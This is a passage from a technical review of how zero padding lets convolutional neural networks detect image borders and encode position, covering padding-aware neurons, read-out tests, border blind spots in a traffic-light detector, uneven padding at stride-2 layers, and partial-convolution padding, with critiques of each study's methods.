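To test whether the network uses these units, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues switched only the 81 padding-aware neurons in ResNet-50 from zero to reflect padding. As a control, they switched 81 other units, chosen at random but matching the number of padding-aware neurons in each layer. In a third version, they switched every convolution in the network. They did not retrain any of the versions.

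They then ran the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet through the networks and computed, for each class c,

ratio(c) = (sum of the probabilities given to c by the changed network) / (sum of the probabilities given to c by the original)

They call this ratio the odds. A ratio below 1 means that the class's probability fell when the units lost the padding, so the padding had been raising it. A ratio above 1 means the opposite.

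With the 81 padding-aware neurons switched, 25 classes lost more than 7% of their probability, and none was an animal. They included drum, muzzle and packet (all at 0.91 times their original probability), candle, tent, backpack, lab coat and scarf. Twelve classes gained more than 7%, and all were animals except sliding door. Cheetah gained the most (1.10 times). The split was nearly the same with a 5% cut-off: the English foxhound was the only animal among the 111 classes that lost probability, and all but five of the 99 that gained were specific kinds of animal. About 40% of ImageNet's classes are animals, so this split is very unlikely to be due to chance.

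It may still be a single effect. The probabilities for each image add up to 1, so animal classes can gain probability only if other classes lose it. The padding-aware neurons might shift probability between animals and all other classes without providing evidence specific to drums or cheetahs.

Switching the random units affected only a few classes, and the most common result was no change. Switching every convolution produced larger changes than switching either set of units, but with no pattern in which classes gained and lost. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues attribute this to noise, since switching every convolution disturbs every layer. But if the border signal generally counts against animals, removing it everywhere should also have favoured them, and the results show no such effect.

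The effect on individual predictions was small. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues ranked the photographs by the sum of the absolute changes in their class scores. Among the 5,000 most affected photographs, the original and changed networks predicted different classes for only 67, or 1.3%. For each of the 30 most affected, both networks predicted the same wrong class. The 5,000th photograph had a total change of about 4, an average of 0.004 for each of the 1,000 class scores.

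With the random units switched, only 13 photographs changed by that much, and the network wrongly labelled 12 of those as a tench, a kind of fish. The padding-aware neurons therefore affect the scores of far more photographs than other units do, but they rarely determine the answer, at least when the network can still get border information from its remaining zero-padded units.

The random control is also limited because Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues had selected the 81 units for their unusual activations at the border. A change of padding was therefore bound to alter these units more than others. The control rules out the possibility that switching any 81 units would have the same effect, but it can't show whether the scores changed because the network lost information about the border or because these units were disturbed more. A better control would disturb other units by the same amount.

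Reflect padding doesn't necessarily remove all information about the border either. Zhou and colleagues measured a coordinate error of 0.036 in their diffusion model with reflect padding, still well below the error for random features.

### Why a classifier might have border detectors

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues offer two explanations for the split between animals and objects, but they tested neither. The first is that photographers may tend to place an animal well inside the picture, while a scarf or a lab coat runs off its edge, so a pattern next to the border would be evidence against an animal. The second is that the network overfits by using the border as a reference point for memorising difficult training images. This would explain why so few answers changed on the validation photographs, which the network had not seen in training. If so, the effect should be larger on the training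 photographs, which would be easy to check.

Work on medical images suggests that networks can learn from framing. In *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) trained a zero-padded U-Net to outline skin lesions on a dataset where most lesions lie near the centre. They tested it on quarters cut from such images, where lesions often touch the border. The network's accuracy declined towards the border, and it rarely marked pixels at the very edge as lesion. A second network, trained on quarters as well, was accurate across the whole image.

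The skin-lesion experiment shows that the arrangement of training images can teach a network to treat the border as background. It is weaker evidence about the padding, because Lin, Weng and colleagues did not train a network with another type of padding for comparison. The first network had also seen few lesions cut off by the frame, which could explain some of its failures. Random cropping can't fully prevent border detectors, since ImageNet classifiers usually train on random crops and still develop them.

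Border detectors might also exist to correct errors that the padding causes. Zero padding makes other units respond to false edges, and a network could learn to cancel those responses if it could tell where the border is. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* gives some support for this. Its image-sharpening networks learned to reduce the extra error near the border to about the same level with every type of padding, even though zeros are an exceptionally poor guess at what lies beyond the edge. Overall error was slightly higher with zeros, which fits the idea that correcting for them uses some of the network's capacity.

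If padding-aware neurons make such corrections in ResNet-50, switching only those units to reflect padding would remove the corrections and leave the false edges in place. The class scores would then change even if the network never used position to recognise anything. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on classifiers.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also warn of a safety problem, stating that a single row or column of zeros anywhere in the input will make padding-aware neurons fire and the network behave unpredictably. They recommend adding such rows and columns to training images as a defence, but report no experiment on either point. The claim is plausible for zeros inserted into the feature maps, since Zhou and colleagues created false borders in a diffusion model that way, but doubtful for a blank row in a photograph. ResNet-50's first layer has a 7 × 7 kernel, so every window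 that covers the blank row also covers six other rows of the picture. The second layer, where padding-aware neurons first appear, would therefore not normally receive a row of zeros.

### Border units in later studies

These results come from three networks designed between 2014 and 2019, and the intervention was done on only one of them. No direct replication seems to exist. More recent work on individual features of vision models mostly uses sparse autoencoders, which are small additional networks that learn to express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These features are often easier to interpret than the model's own units.

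Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The paper describes features for curves, brightness gradients and boundaries within a picture, such as the edge of an area of fur, but none for the image border. This is weak evidence against padding-aware neurons, because the paper presents selected examples, not a complete list. The autoencoders were also trained on only ten positions from each photograph, sampled in a way that favoured large activations, so they could have missed weak responses at the border.

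Sparse autoencoders may generally be poor at finding border features. *SAeUron* (2025) describes autoencoders trained on the activations of Stable Diffusion, whose features were active less often at the borders of images than in the central regions. These autoencoders keep only the strongest responses in each batch, so responses from the middle of the image can displace a faint signal from the border.

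The clearest position features so far come from vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and exchange information between them through a mechanism called attention. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) studied four transformers that add a learned location code to each patch. Of a sparse autoencoder's 3,840 features, between 18 and 24 responded to position in each model. In the model the paper examined most closely, nearly all of these features covered a band of one or two rows or columns, and together the bands covered the whole image. When Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches, the content moved but the bands stayed in place.

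They also ran a kind of control that no one has yet run on the padding-aware neurons. When they replaced each patch's position features with those of the same patch in another image, which kept the encoded position correct, accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. When they swapped the features between patches of the same image, which made the encoded positions wrong, accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points more than in the first test. Both swaps replace the same features, so the difference must come from the position they encode. The result does not carry over directly to convolutional networks, because the designers of these transformers deliberately supplied the position codes.

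Mannes and colleagues found that the image border also mattered in four other transformers, even though these had no padding. These models use rotary position encoding, which gives attention only the distance and direction between two patches, not their locations in the image. They trained linear classifiers to read each patch's row and column from the activations after the first few layers. The classifiers were right for 95% to 100% of patches at the border but only 14% to 56% of those at the centre. When they blocked attention to the extra tokens that don't represent patches, accuracy at the border fell to between 72% and 91%. They conclude that the models derive position from the border, where a patch has neighbours on one side only.

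## How strong is the position signal, and does padding or training create it?

Padding-aware neurons are single units that respond to the border, but a network could also spread position information over hundreds of units, none of which looks like a border detector. Islam, Jia and Bruce tested for this in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* They took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, froze the weights, and trained one extra convolutional layer, the read-out, to turn the feature maps into a ramp that rises steadily from left to right. The ramp was the same for every photograph, so the read-out could succeed only if the maps contained clues to horizontal position.

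### Reading coordinates from frozen feature maps

The read-out had a 3 × 3 kernel and no padding, so it could not add a border signal of its own. Its input combined maps from five depths of the network, resized to 28 × 28. Islam, Jia and Bruce scored its output by rank correlation, which is 1 if the output puts all positions in the right order and about 0 if the order is random. The table gives the scores for the left-to-right ramp.

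| Test images | Read-out alone | VGG16 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | .012 | .742 | .933 |
| All black | 0 | .751 | .987 |
| All white | 0 | .873 | .994 |
| Random noise | .001 | .591 | .973 |

The uniform black and white images provide the best evidence because all their patches are identical, so only the border can distinguish left from right. The content of a photograph can hint at position. For a top-to-bottom ramp, the read-out alone scored .131 on photographs but 0 on black and white images, presumably because skies are usually at the top.

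When the read-out received one stage of VGG16 at a time, its score on photographs rose from .101 at the first stage to .344, .472, .610 and .657 at the next four. Later stages also give the read-out more maps, 512 in the last two compared with 64 in the first, but the fifth stage scored higher than the fourth with the same number of maps. We would expect the score to rise with depth if each layer carries the border signal further inward.

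The score also depends on the read-out. With VGG16, a 1 × 1 kernel scored .542 and a 7 × 7 kernel scored .828. The scores therefore measure how easily a particular read-out can recover position, rather than a single amount of position information.

Islam, Jia and Bruce removed the padding from VGG16 to test whether it was the source of the position signal, and the score fell from .742 to .381. They kept the weights trained with padding, so some of the fall may come from damage to the network. Part of the remaining .381 may come from content, since a patch with the main subject at its right edge probably lies left of centre. Resizing may also contribute. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a 2021 follow-up from the same group, notes that unpadded maps shrink by different amounts, so stretching them to a common size leaves them slightly misaligned. The misalignment varies across the image,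 and a network could use it as a clue to position.

Islam, Jia and Bruce did train unpadded networks from scratch for two other tasks. Without padding, the accuracy score fell from .78 to .36 on one dataset for finding the most eye-catching object, and from 23.1% to 12.3% for labelling every pixel with a category. They took these drops as evidence that the tasks need position information from the padding.

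The follow-up undermines this reading. One of its tests involved labelling pixels in small pictures pasted onto a black background. A padded VGG-11 scored 64.1% and an unpadded one 9.2%, but the unpadded network's last map had only 3 × 3 positions instead of 7 × 7. Stretching the maps back to full size raised its score to 61.9%, so the shrinking caused nearly all of the loss. Stretching recovered less on a white background, where the unpadded network reached 49.2% and the padded one scored 58.6%.

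Texture recognition gives another reason for caution, because a texture's position in the image should not matter. On one texture dataset, a ResNet-50 scored 81.7% with zero padding and 76.3% without padding. The loss is about as large as in street scenes, where position is useful and another network's pixel-labelling score fell from 74.0% to 69.1%. Removing padding must therefore do harm in other ways, such as by making filters cover the edges of the image less often. Reflect padding did best on the textures, at 85.0%. The position signal from zeros may hurt accuracy here, but the false edges that zeros create could have the same effect.

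### Comparing padding types and background colours

*Position, Padding and Predictions* avoided mismatched weights by training a small five-layer VGG separately with each type of padding. It then tested how well a read-out on the last layer could reproduce the ramp and a blob in the middle of the image.

| Padding during training | Ramp | Blob |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | .406 | .591 |
| Zero, with outputs rescaled near the border | .424 | .604 |
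| Circular | .296 | .455 |
| Replicate | .218 | .396 |
| Reflect | .212 | .409 |
| None | .204 | .429 |

The last row serves as a baseline because an unpadded network has no padded values to detect. Its scores presumably reflect image content and perhaps the read-out's procedure. Relative to this baseline, zero padding adds about .2 on the ramp and circular padding about .09, while replicate and reflect padding add almost nothing. *Position, Padding and Predictions* suggests that circular padding comes second because opposite sides of a photograph rarely match, which leaves a visible seam. The paper doesn't report how much these scores vary between training runs.

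The paper also tested whether background colour matters. It pasted pictures of objects, each 32 pixels wide, at random places on a larger canvas and trained ResNet-18 networks to name the object. On a canvas three pictures wide, every version scored about 82% or 83%. The table shows the results on a canvas 13 pictures wide, where guessing would score 10%.

| Canvas | Zero padding | No padding |
|---|---|---|
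| Black | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| Average colour | 80.5% | 48.7% |
| White | 79.7% | 24.9% |

The paper's explanation, that the black canvas replaces the missing padding and so supplies position information, is doubtful because zeros around a pasted picture mark its edge and look the same wherever it lies on the canvas. Knowing the position also doesn't help with the task. A simpler explanation is that a white or coloured background activates units across the rest of the canvas, so the picture, which fills only one of 169 cells, has little effect on the average. This doesn't explain why zero padding keeps the network from failing on a white canvas, but the experiment does not show that the border helps there by providing coordinates.

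The same paper estimated what share of a network's final features encodes location by checking which features agreed between images that shared a location but not an object. For pixel labelling on a black canvas seven pictures wide, the share was 15.2% with zero padding and 12.7% without. In every network, the estimated share for object class was within 0.3 percentage points of the share for location. The paper concludes that encoding location is linked to encoding objects, but such close figures may reflect something common to both estimates, such as how strongly features agree between images in general.

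### Comparing artificial padding with real surroundings

Lin and colleagues argue that the read-out test is too noisy to compare paddings. They repeated it, with the blob as the target, on five separately trained copies of each network. For trained VGG-19 networks, the average score was between .102 and .142 for every type of padding, with a standard deviation of about .14. Repeating the test on a single network gave nearly as much variation, so most of the noise comes from training the read-out.

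The objection holds for VGG-19 and ResNet-50 but is weaker for EfficientNet, where zero padding scored .667 and circular padding .020, with standard deviations of about .12. This difference is too large to be noise, and it agrees with the earlier finding that zero padding gives the clearest signal.

Lin and colleagues also argue that how well a ramp or blob is drawn is a poor measure of the strength of the signal behind it. They propose to measure the effect of padding directly, by comparing the network's usual feature maps with those it produces when real image content replaces the padding. They collected 480 large satellite images. For VGG-19, which normally receives images 224 pixels wide, they cut out squares 460 pixels wide and ran them through the network without padding. The maps shrink at each layer, and the last one has 14 × 14 positions, the same as when the network pads an ordinary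 input. Every position then has two values, one computed with real surroundings and one with artificial padding.

If F(real) and F(padded) are these two values in a given layer, the measure at each position is

P = average over images of |F(real) − F(padded)|

and its signal-to-noise form is

SNR = (average of P over positions) / (standard deviation of F(padded) over positions)

The division reflects the idea that a signal is easier to pick out of a map that otherwise varies little. The two sets of maps also have to line up exactly, but some layers pad one side more than the other, which shifts the early maps in ResNet-50 by up to 16 positions.

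The table shows the signal-to-noise scores in the last layer measured, before and after training on ImageNet.

| Padding | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | .067 → 1.229 | .092 → .817 | .507 → .759 |
| Circular | 0 → 1.149 | .045 → .702 | .301 → .433 |
| Reflect | 0 → 1.202 | .029 → .696 | .225 → .467 |
| Replicate | 0 → 1.249 | .023 → .746 | .263 → .526 |
| Random | 0 → 1.237 | .033 → .665 | .361 → .569 |

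Lin and colleagues conclude that the pattern is "primarily a learning artifact" and depends much less on the type of padding. The VGG-19 scores seem to fit this well, since they rise during training from near zero to about the same level with every type of padding. The EfficientNet scores fit poorly, because with zero padding two thirds of the final score was there before training.

Even for VGG-19, much of the rise in the signal-to-noise score comes from its denominator. With zero padding, the score grew 18-fold while the average difference between the two sets of maps grew only from .0132 to .0176, so the rest of the map must have become much flatter relative to the difference. In a VGG16 trained to find eye-catching objects, the score rose eightfold even though the average difference fell from .0068 to .0049. The raw differences are also an imperfect guide, because training can change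 the scale of a whole layer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the architecture and weights and cannot show the effect of changing the architecture.

The zeros in the VGG-19 column are also odd. No padding can reproduce what lies beyond the frame, so some difference should appear before training too. Perhaps an untrained VGG-19 loses so much of the picture that its last maps are almost uniform. Padding that copies nearby values would then match the surroundings, as it did with the constant inputs in the billiards experiment, and the rise after training would be partly due to the network starting to pass on the picture at all.

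A more basic problem is that the measure takes absolute values before averaging. Suppose padding makes a border value 2 too high in one image and 2 too low in another. The average error is 0, so the padding has left no consistent mark that a network could use to find the border, yet the average absolute error is 2. Lin and colleagues define the pattern as the part of the padding's effect that stays constant across images, but their formula also counts effects that vary. A network that had come to rely on wide surroundings would score high simply because padding fills those surroundings with incorrect values.

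Averaging the signed differences first would separate the two. Lin and colleagues do show, for a ResNet-50 with random padding, that the padded and real maps become easier to tell apart as they include more images. So some of the pattern is probably consistent, but the scores don't measure how much.

### Random padding and growth during training

Lin and colleagues designed the random padding in the table to leave networks nothing to detect. They drew each padded value from a normal distribution centred halfway between the lowest and highest values in the nearest part of the map, with a standard deviation of half that range, so the padding nearly repeats its neighbours in flat areas and varies widely in busy ones. Trained classifiers scored about as high with random padding as with the other types, and Lin and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned to detect the padding despite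 its randomness.

The scores alone can't support that conclusion, because random values are bound to differ from the real surroundings. The Red-Green test provides better evidence. With the heights swapped on a black background, full convolution scored 20.8% with random padding and 93.7% with replicate padding. Full convolution loses no responses at the border, so the network with random padding had probably learned to recognise the random values, perhaps because, unlike real pixels, they don't resemble their neighbours. The effect was not consistent, since full convolution with random padding scored 66.7% on a grey background.

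Lin and colleagues also measured the pattern every ten epochs (passes through the training images). It grew sharply within the first ten epochs at all four depths they examined, and in most networks it then grew slowly until training ended. With random padding, some middle layers developed a weaker pattern, but the last layer caught up. They infer that the network builds the pattern "purposely as a favorable representation to assist its learning".

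Training favours weights that reduce the network's errors, so the claim that it creates the border signal on purpose must mean that the signal reduces errors. The signal's growth during training is consistent with that claim, but it could also be a side effect. Networks change fastest early in training anyway, and units that come to depend on wide surroundings will react more to any padding. The pattern is strongest in the corners, and Lin and colleagues say the reason is unknown. Geometry may be enough to explain it, because a large window centred on a corner has three quarters of its area outside the image, compared with half for a window centred on an edge.

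Comparing types of padding gives mixed evidence on whether the pattern improves accuracy. In VGG-19, circular padding had the lowest signal-to-noise score and the highest accuracy, 74.5%, although all five types of padding were within a percentage point of each other. In EfficientNet, zero padding had both the highest score and the highest accuracy. This is a weak test, since every padded classifier had some pattern. VGG-19 without padding reached only 62.0%, but that drop may again have other causes.

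An experiment by Islam, Jia and Bruce gives stronger support to the idea that the position signal depends on how useful position is for the task. They ran the read-out test on VGG networks trained for three tasks. On images of random noise, the network trained to classify images scored .591, the one trained to find eye-catching objects .965, and the one trained to label every pixel .985. Noise contains no objects or skies, so the differences must come from the networks. Position is more useful for the second and third tasks, and training on them made it much easier to read. The three networks were also trained on different photographs, which may account for some of the difference.

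Zero padding provides a readable position signal even before training. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, untrained VGG-19 networks scored .518 on the read-out test with zero padding and about 0 with every other type of padding. The zeros probably create a difference at the border, and training then determines how strongly and how far the network carries it. The evidence for the other types is less clear, because they start with little or no signal and the measure of what they gain from training is unreliable.

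After training, the read-out score for zero-padded VGG-19 fell to .142, while the signal-to-noise score rose. Both results may be correct, although Lin and colleagues regard the disagreement as a failure of the read-out test. The maps of an untrained network probably change little from image to image, which makes the border easy to read. In a trained network, the padding can have a larger effect but still be harder to read because the maps also respond to the image's content.

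Neither test shows that a network uses its position signal. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* cites the read-out test to support its claim that its drone controller uses zero padding as a source of position information. The test shows only that an added layer can recover coordinates, not that the network's own later layers do so. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues changed the padding of border-detecting units in ResNet-50, few of the network's predictions changed.

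### Why studies disagree about networks without padding

The three groups seem to contradict one another about unpadded networks. *Position, Padding and Predictions* states that a lack of padding "precludes position encoding". Kayhan and van Gemert call unpadded convolution the type most prone to exploiting position. Unpadded networks score exactly zero on Lin and colleagues' measure.

The first two statements concern different outputs. A single value in an unpadded feature map gives no information about where its patch lies, so a read-out that uses a few neighbouring values can learn position only from the content. Kayhan and van Gemert studied the network's final output, which can depend on position because an unpadded layer loses some responses near the border.

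Lin and colleagues' score is zero for another reason. An unpadded layer computes the same values whatever lies beyond the image, so they find no difference when they compare against real surroundings. They designed the measure to isolate padding's contribution, so a zero score does not mean the network's output is independent of position.

The word "precludes" is therefore too strong unless it refers only to individual values in a feature map. In Lin and colleagues' Red-Green runs on a black background, the unpadded network classified almost entirely by height. They suggest that its large receptive field let it gradually construct coordinates for every pixel. Lost responses are a better explanation, because an unpadded network cannot assign coordinates to the pixels of a uniform background.

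Position can also affect the answer because pixels near the edge have fewer paths through which they can influence the output. Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?* that this gap grows exponentially with depth in an unpadded network. In a long row with three-wide kernels, a value in the middle can affect the output through 3 paths after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three. The first value always has a single path, because only one window covers it in each layer. With ordinary zero padding, the first value has 2, 5 and 13 paths, so the gap is much smaller but remains. Removing the padding keeps border marks out of the feature maps, but it makes the final answer depend more on how close an object is to the edge.

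## Why do border effects differ from side to side, and what harm do they do?

Zero padding adds the same number of zeros to every side of a feature map, but many networks respond differently at the left border and the right, or at the top and the bottom. Alsallakh and colleagues noticed this in *Mind the Pad* while investigating a fault in a traffic-light detector. The detector found a small but clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although the light had moved only slightly up or down.

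### Lines in a detector's feature maps

The detector is a publicly available model with a common design called SSD. It finds small objects using the 512 feature maps of its 11th convolutional layer. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged each unit's maps over all the test scenes. One unit responded mainly to the top half of the picture and another mainly to the street, both plausible features to learn from road scenes. But the averages also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

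To isolate the lines, they gave the detector an image of zeros, so that any variation within a feature map had to come from the borders. The first layer's average map was uniform because its padding was also zeros. That layer's biases turned the zeros into non-zero values, as in the billiards experiment, so the second layer's zero padding differed from its input. The second layer's average map was uniform except for a one-pixel frame, which was lower than the interior on the left and higher on the other three sides. The frame grew thicker and more varied with each layer. At the eighth layer, lines began to spread inwards, much like those in the maps of real scenes.

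This diagnostic needs only one image and no labels, but it doesn't work with symmetric padding, because a blank image then gives uniform maps in every layer by construction. For that case, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the maps of 30 random images instead.

The lines matter because they can make SSD miss traffic lights. SSD lays a grid of 45 × 80 positions over the picture and scores each position for "traffic light" and for "background". On the blank image, the background score was higher everywhere, as it should be, but the gap was larger in a band near the top. A real light in that band has to overcome this larger gap. In one road scene, the detector gave a highly visible light in the band a score of 7%, far too low to count as a detection. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the whole picture up or down, the score became high. They also tested a light at one location after another,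 and the detector missed it exactly where the band lay.

They then switched the detector to symmetric padding, before any retraining. It now found lights in the former blind spot, and its scores were nearly constant across the picture apart from a regular ripple caused by the grid. This is strong evidence that the padded zeros caused the blind spot, since only the padding had changed.

Retraining with symmetric padding also improved the detector's average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. It rose from 80.2% to 83.2% when a predicted box had to overlap the true one by at least 20%, from 49.6% to 57.0% at 50% overlap, and from 3.7% to 8.4% at 75%. The proportional gain was largest at the strictest overlap requirement. This fits another finding from the blank image, that the lines distorted the positions of the predicted boxes as well as the scores.

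### Padding that only one side uses

The differences between sides come from layers with a stride of 2. Suppose such a layer receives a row of six ones, adds a zero at each end and applies the kernel (1, 1, 1). The kernel covers positions 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7 of the padded row. Another step would need a ninth position, but the row has only eight, so the kernel never reaches the zero on the right. The output is 2 3 3, which is lower only at the left end. With seven ones, the kernel also covers positions 7–9 and the output is 2 3 3 2. The same thing happens at real image sizes.

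| Input width | Padded width | Last positions covered | Output width | Zeros used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 5–7 | 3 | Left only |
| 7 | 9 | 7–9 | 4 | Both |
| 224 | 226 | 223–225 | 112 | Left only |
| 225 | 227 | 225–227 | 113 | Both |

A layer uses its padding evenly if the last placement of the kernel ends exactly where the padded row ends. For an input i wide, an output o wide, a kernel k wide, a stride s and p zeros at each end, this means

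i = s(o − 1) + k − 2p

With k = 3, s = 2 and p = 1, the condition becomes i = 2o − 1, so the input width must be odd. ResNet and MobileNet classifiers contain five layers that halve the map, and each must meet the condition. If the final map is a + 1 positions wide, the maps before it must be 2a + 1, 4a + 1, 8a + 1 and 16a + 1 wide, and the image must be 32a + 1 wide. Suitable image widths therefore include 193, 225 and 257.

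An image 225 pixels wide produces maps 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8 positions wide. The usual width of 224 gives 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, so all five layers receive an even-sized input and leave zeros unused on the right and at the bottom. (ResNet's first layer, which has a 7 × 7 kernel and three zeros on each side, leaves only one of the three unused on those sides.) Researchers have kept to 224 since AlexNet, an early and influential classifier, so that they can compare results. The size also suits VGG networks, which need a multiple of 32 because they halve their maps with unpadded 2 × 2 max pooling.

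### Lopsided kernels and the retraining test

In the 3 × 3 layers with uneven padding, the top and left sides of the kernels overlap padded zeros during training, but the bottom and right sides never do. To see whether this affects the weights, Alsallakh and colleagues averaged all the kernels in a layer into a single 3 × 3 block. Individual kernels are weighted towards particular directions, but these biases largely cancel out, so the average is usually close to symmetric about its centre. But in three ResNets trained on 224-pixel images, some averages at or near the halving layers were strongly lopsided.

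Retraining on 225-pixel images made these averages much more symmetric. Alsallakh and colleagues enlarged the images by adding a one-pixel-wide strip of constant pixels to randomly chosen sides, which added no new information. Accuracy on ImageNet rose in all five networks they tested.

| Image width | MobileNet | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 68.19% | 69.93% | 73.30% | 75.65% | 77.37% |
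| 225 | 68.80% | 70.27% | 73.72% | 76.01% | 77.67% |

If the size made no difference, 225 would give better results in all five comparisons by chance about one time in 32. But the gains are small, and the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs. In a separate comparison of paddings, a ResNet-50 trained at 224 reached 76.15% accuracy, higher than the 76.01% at 225, so other training details can matter as much as the extra pixel.

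As a control, Alsallakh and colleagues retrained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 226-pixel images and found no further improvement. They took this as evidence that even padding, rather than the larger image, had produced the gain. But 226-pixel and 225-pixel images both become 113 positions wide after the first layer and stay the same size from then on. Both have even padding in the last four halving layers, and both end in an 8 × 8 map instead of a 7 × 7 one, so the larger maps could also explain the gain. A width of 256 would be a better control, because it also ends in an 8 × 8 map but has uneven padding throughout.

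Another of their results supports the original explanation better. A ResNet-18 trained at 224 with circular padding reached 70.28% accuracy, almost exactly matching the 225-pixel version, although its maps were no larger. Its average kernels were also highly symmetric. But circular padding removes all the zeros, so this test can't separate the harm done by uneven zeros from the harm done by zeros in general.

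The evidence about the kernels is stronger than the evidence about accuracy. VGG-16's kernel averages stayed mostly symmetric even when it was trained at an image size of 225, where its first pooling layer skips the last row and column. The explanation predicts this result because VGG-16 has no learned kernels that move in steps of 2 over padded zeros.

Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, extended the analysis to more networks and gave each layer a symmetry score. They scaled the average kernel to length 1, compared it with its seven rotations and reflections, and computed

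S = 1 − (1/14) × (sum of the seven distances between the kernel and its transformed copies)

A perfectly symmetric kernel scores 1. In a ResNet-18 from PyTorch's library of pretrained models, the score dropped sharply at layers with a stride of 2, and several other models in the library showed drops at or near such layers.

The symmetry emerged during training and depended on the task, not on the architecture alone. A VGG-16 trained to read house numbers had highly symmetric averages in most layers, while one trained to count heads did not. A single 3 × 3 average can therefore combine a symmetry that depends on the task with a distortion that depends on the image size.

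### Path counts and the fovea

Uneven padding also changes how many paths lead from each pixel to the output. In *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, Alsallakh and colleagues worked out how far inwards the shortage of paths near a border reaches. For ordinary kernels, each layer adds

(k − p − s) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

pixels to the width of the affected zone. A padded 3 × 3 layer with a stride of 1 adds one position of its own map, which corresponds to more and more image pixels as the maps shrink. In ResNet-50, three such layers add 4 pixels each, three add 8, five add 16 and two add 32, for a total of 180.

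Only pixels more than 180 pixels from every border have the full number of paths, so the image must be over 360 pixels wide to contain any. A standard 224-pixel photograph has none. With a 257-pixel image, the counts are the same on all sides. With a 256-pixel image, they are lower on the right and at the bottom, which moves the peak towards the top left. (The counts also form a fine grid where kernels overlap unevenly.)

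Alsallakh and colleagues call this shortage "foveation", after the fovea, the small central part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The comparison has limits, because the fovea gets its sharpness from closely packed light-sensitive cells, whereas an image has the same density of pixels everywhere. People also move their eyes to bring interesting things into the fovea, but the architecture of a convolutional network fixes the position of its favoured region. Because the affected zone has a fixed width in pixels, it takes up a larger share of a small image than of a large one.

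They also suggest that connections of this kind might explain why retinas have a fovea. This remains speculation about biology, because their support comes from other artificial networks, including one that learned to sample the centre of its view more densely. The count is also only a rough guide to networks. It treats every weight as 1, so it measures how many ways a pixel can affect the output, but the size of the effect depends on the trained weights.

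### Why objects near the border are harder to detect

Object detectors commonly perform worse near the edges of images, which blind spots and missing paths might seem to explain. *Zone Evaluation* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured the drop in performance by dividing images into five nested zones and scoring detectors separately in each. All 13 detectors in its main comparison did worst in the outermost zone and best in the central one. GFocal, for example, had an average precision of 31.1 in the outermost zone and 43.8 in the centre.

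Zheng and colleagues then tested whether position itself was responsible. They cut 14,976 objects out of photographs, scaled them to the same size and placed them in a 3 × 3 grid on black images 600 pixels wide. The central cell scored lowest. Objects taken from the centres of photographs were easier to detect than the others, wherever they stood in the grid. They conclude that objects near the border look different from those in the centre, and that detectors are trained on fewer of them.

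Reducing the number of positive training examples in the central zone reversed the usual pattern, making the detector better near the border than in the centre.

This is good evidence that padding is not the main reason for the general weakness near borders, but it doesn't rule out narrow blind spots like the one in the traffic-light detector. The grid tested only nine positions. The middle of an outer cell is 100 pixels from the nearest edge, while the outermost zone of such an image would reach only 60 pixels in. A thin band of missed detections could easily fall between the test positions. The zero-image diagnostic would be a better way to look for one.

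### Alternatives to zero padding

Most of the alternatives fill the frame with values from the map. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2018), in *Partial Convolution based Padding*, instead treat the frame as missing data. Their layer adds up the products over the real values only, then multiplies the sum by

(positions in the kernel) / (positions that lie over real values)

before adding the bias. For a 3 × 3 kernel, this factor is 9/6 = 1.5 along an edge and 9/4 = 2.25 in a corner. With the kernel (1, 1, 1) on a row of ones, the sum at the left end is 2, and multiplying by 3/2 gives 3, the same as in the interior. With the kernel (−1, 1, 0), however, the interior gives 0 and the left end gives 1.5, a stronger border mark than the 1 that zero padding produces. Partial convolution therefore corrects for missing values on average but doesn't hide the border from every unit.

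Liu and colleagues trained each of five networks five times with each type of padding. The table gives the average ImageNet accuracies.

| Network | Zero | Partial convolution | Reflect | Replicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.68% | 74.00% | 73.46% | 73.76% |
| VGG-19 | 74.44% | 75.13% | 74.00% | 74.33% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 76.61% | 76.17% | 76.21% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.83% | 78.19% | 77.85% | 77.90% |
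| ResNet-152 | 78.18% | 78.43% | 77.81% | 78.02% |

Partial convolution performed best every time, with gains of 0.25 to 0.69 percentage points over zero padding. Reflect and replicate padding performed about as well as zero padding or slightly worse. The largest gain was in VGG-19, which has no uneven padding at this image size, so evening out the padding can't be the only benefit.

Partial convolution helped more near the border. In a network that labels every pixel of a street scene, Liu and colleagues found that it raised the score by 0.38 points when they counted whole image tiles, and by 1.25 points when they counted only a thin outer frame.

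In another pixel-labelling network, Alsallakh and colleagues found that partial convolution made the labels more consistent. The share of pixels that kept their label rose from 91.4% to 93.6% when the image was mirrored, and from 95.4% to 98.1% when it was shifted. The usual measure of labelling quality hardly changed, from 60.5% to 60.7%. They link the gain in consistency to more symmetric kernels, although removing the padding zeros may also have contributed.

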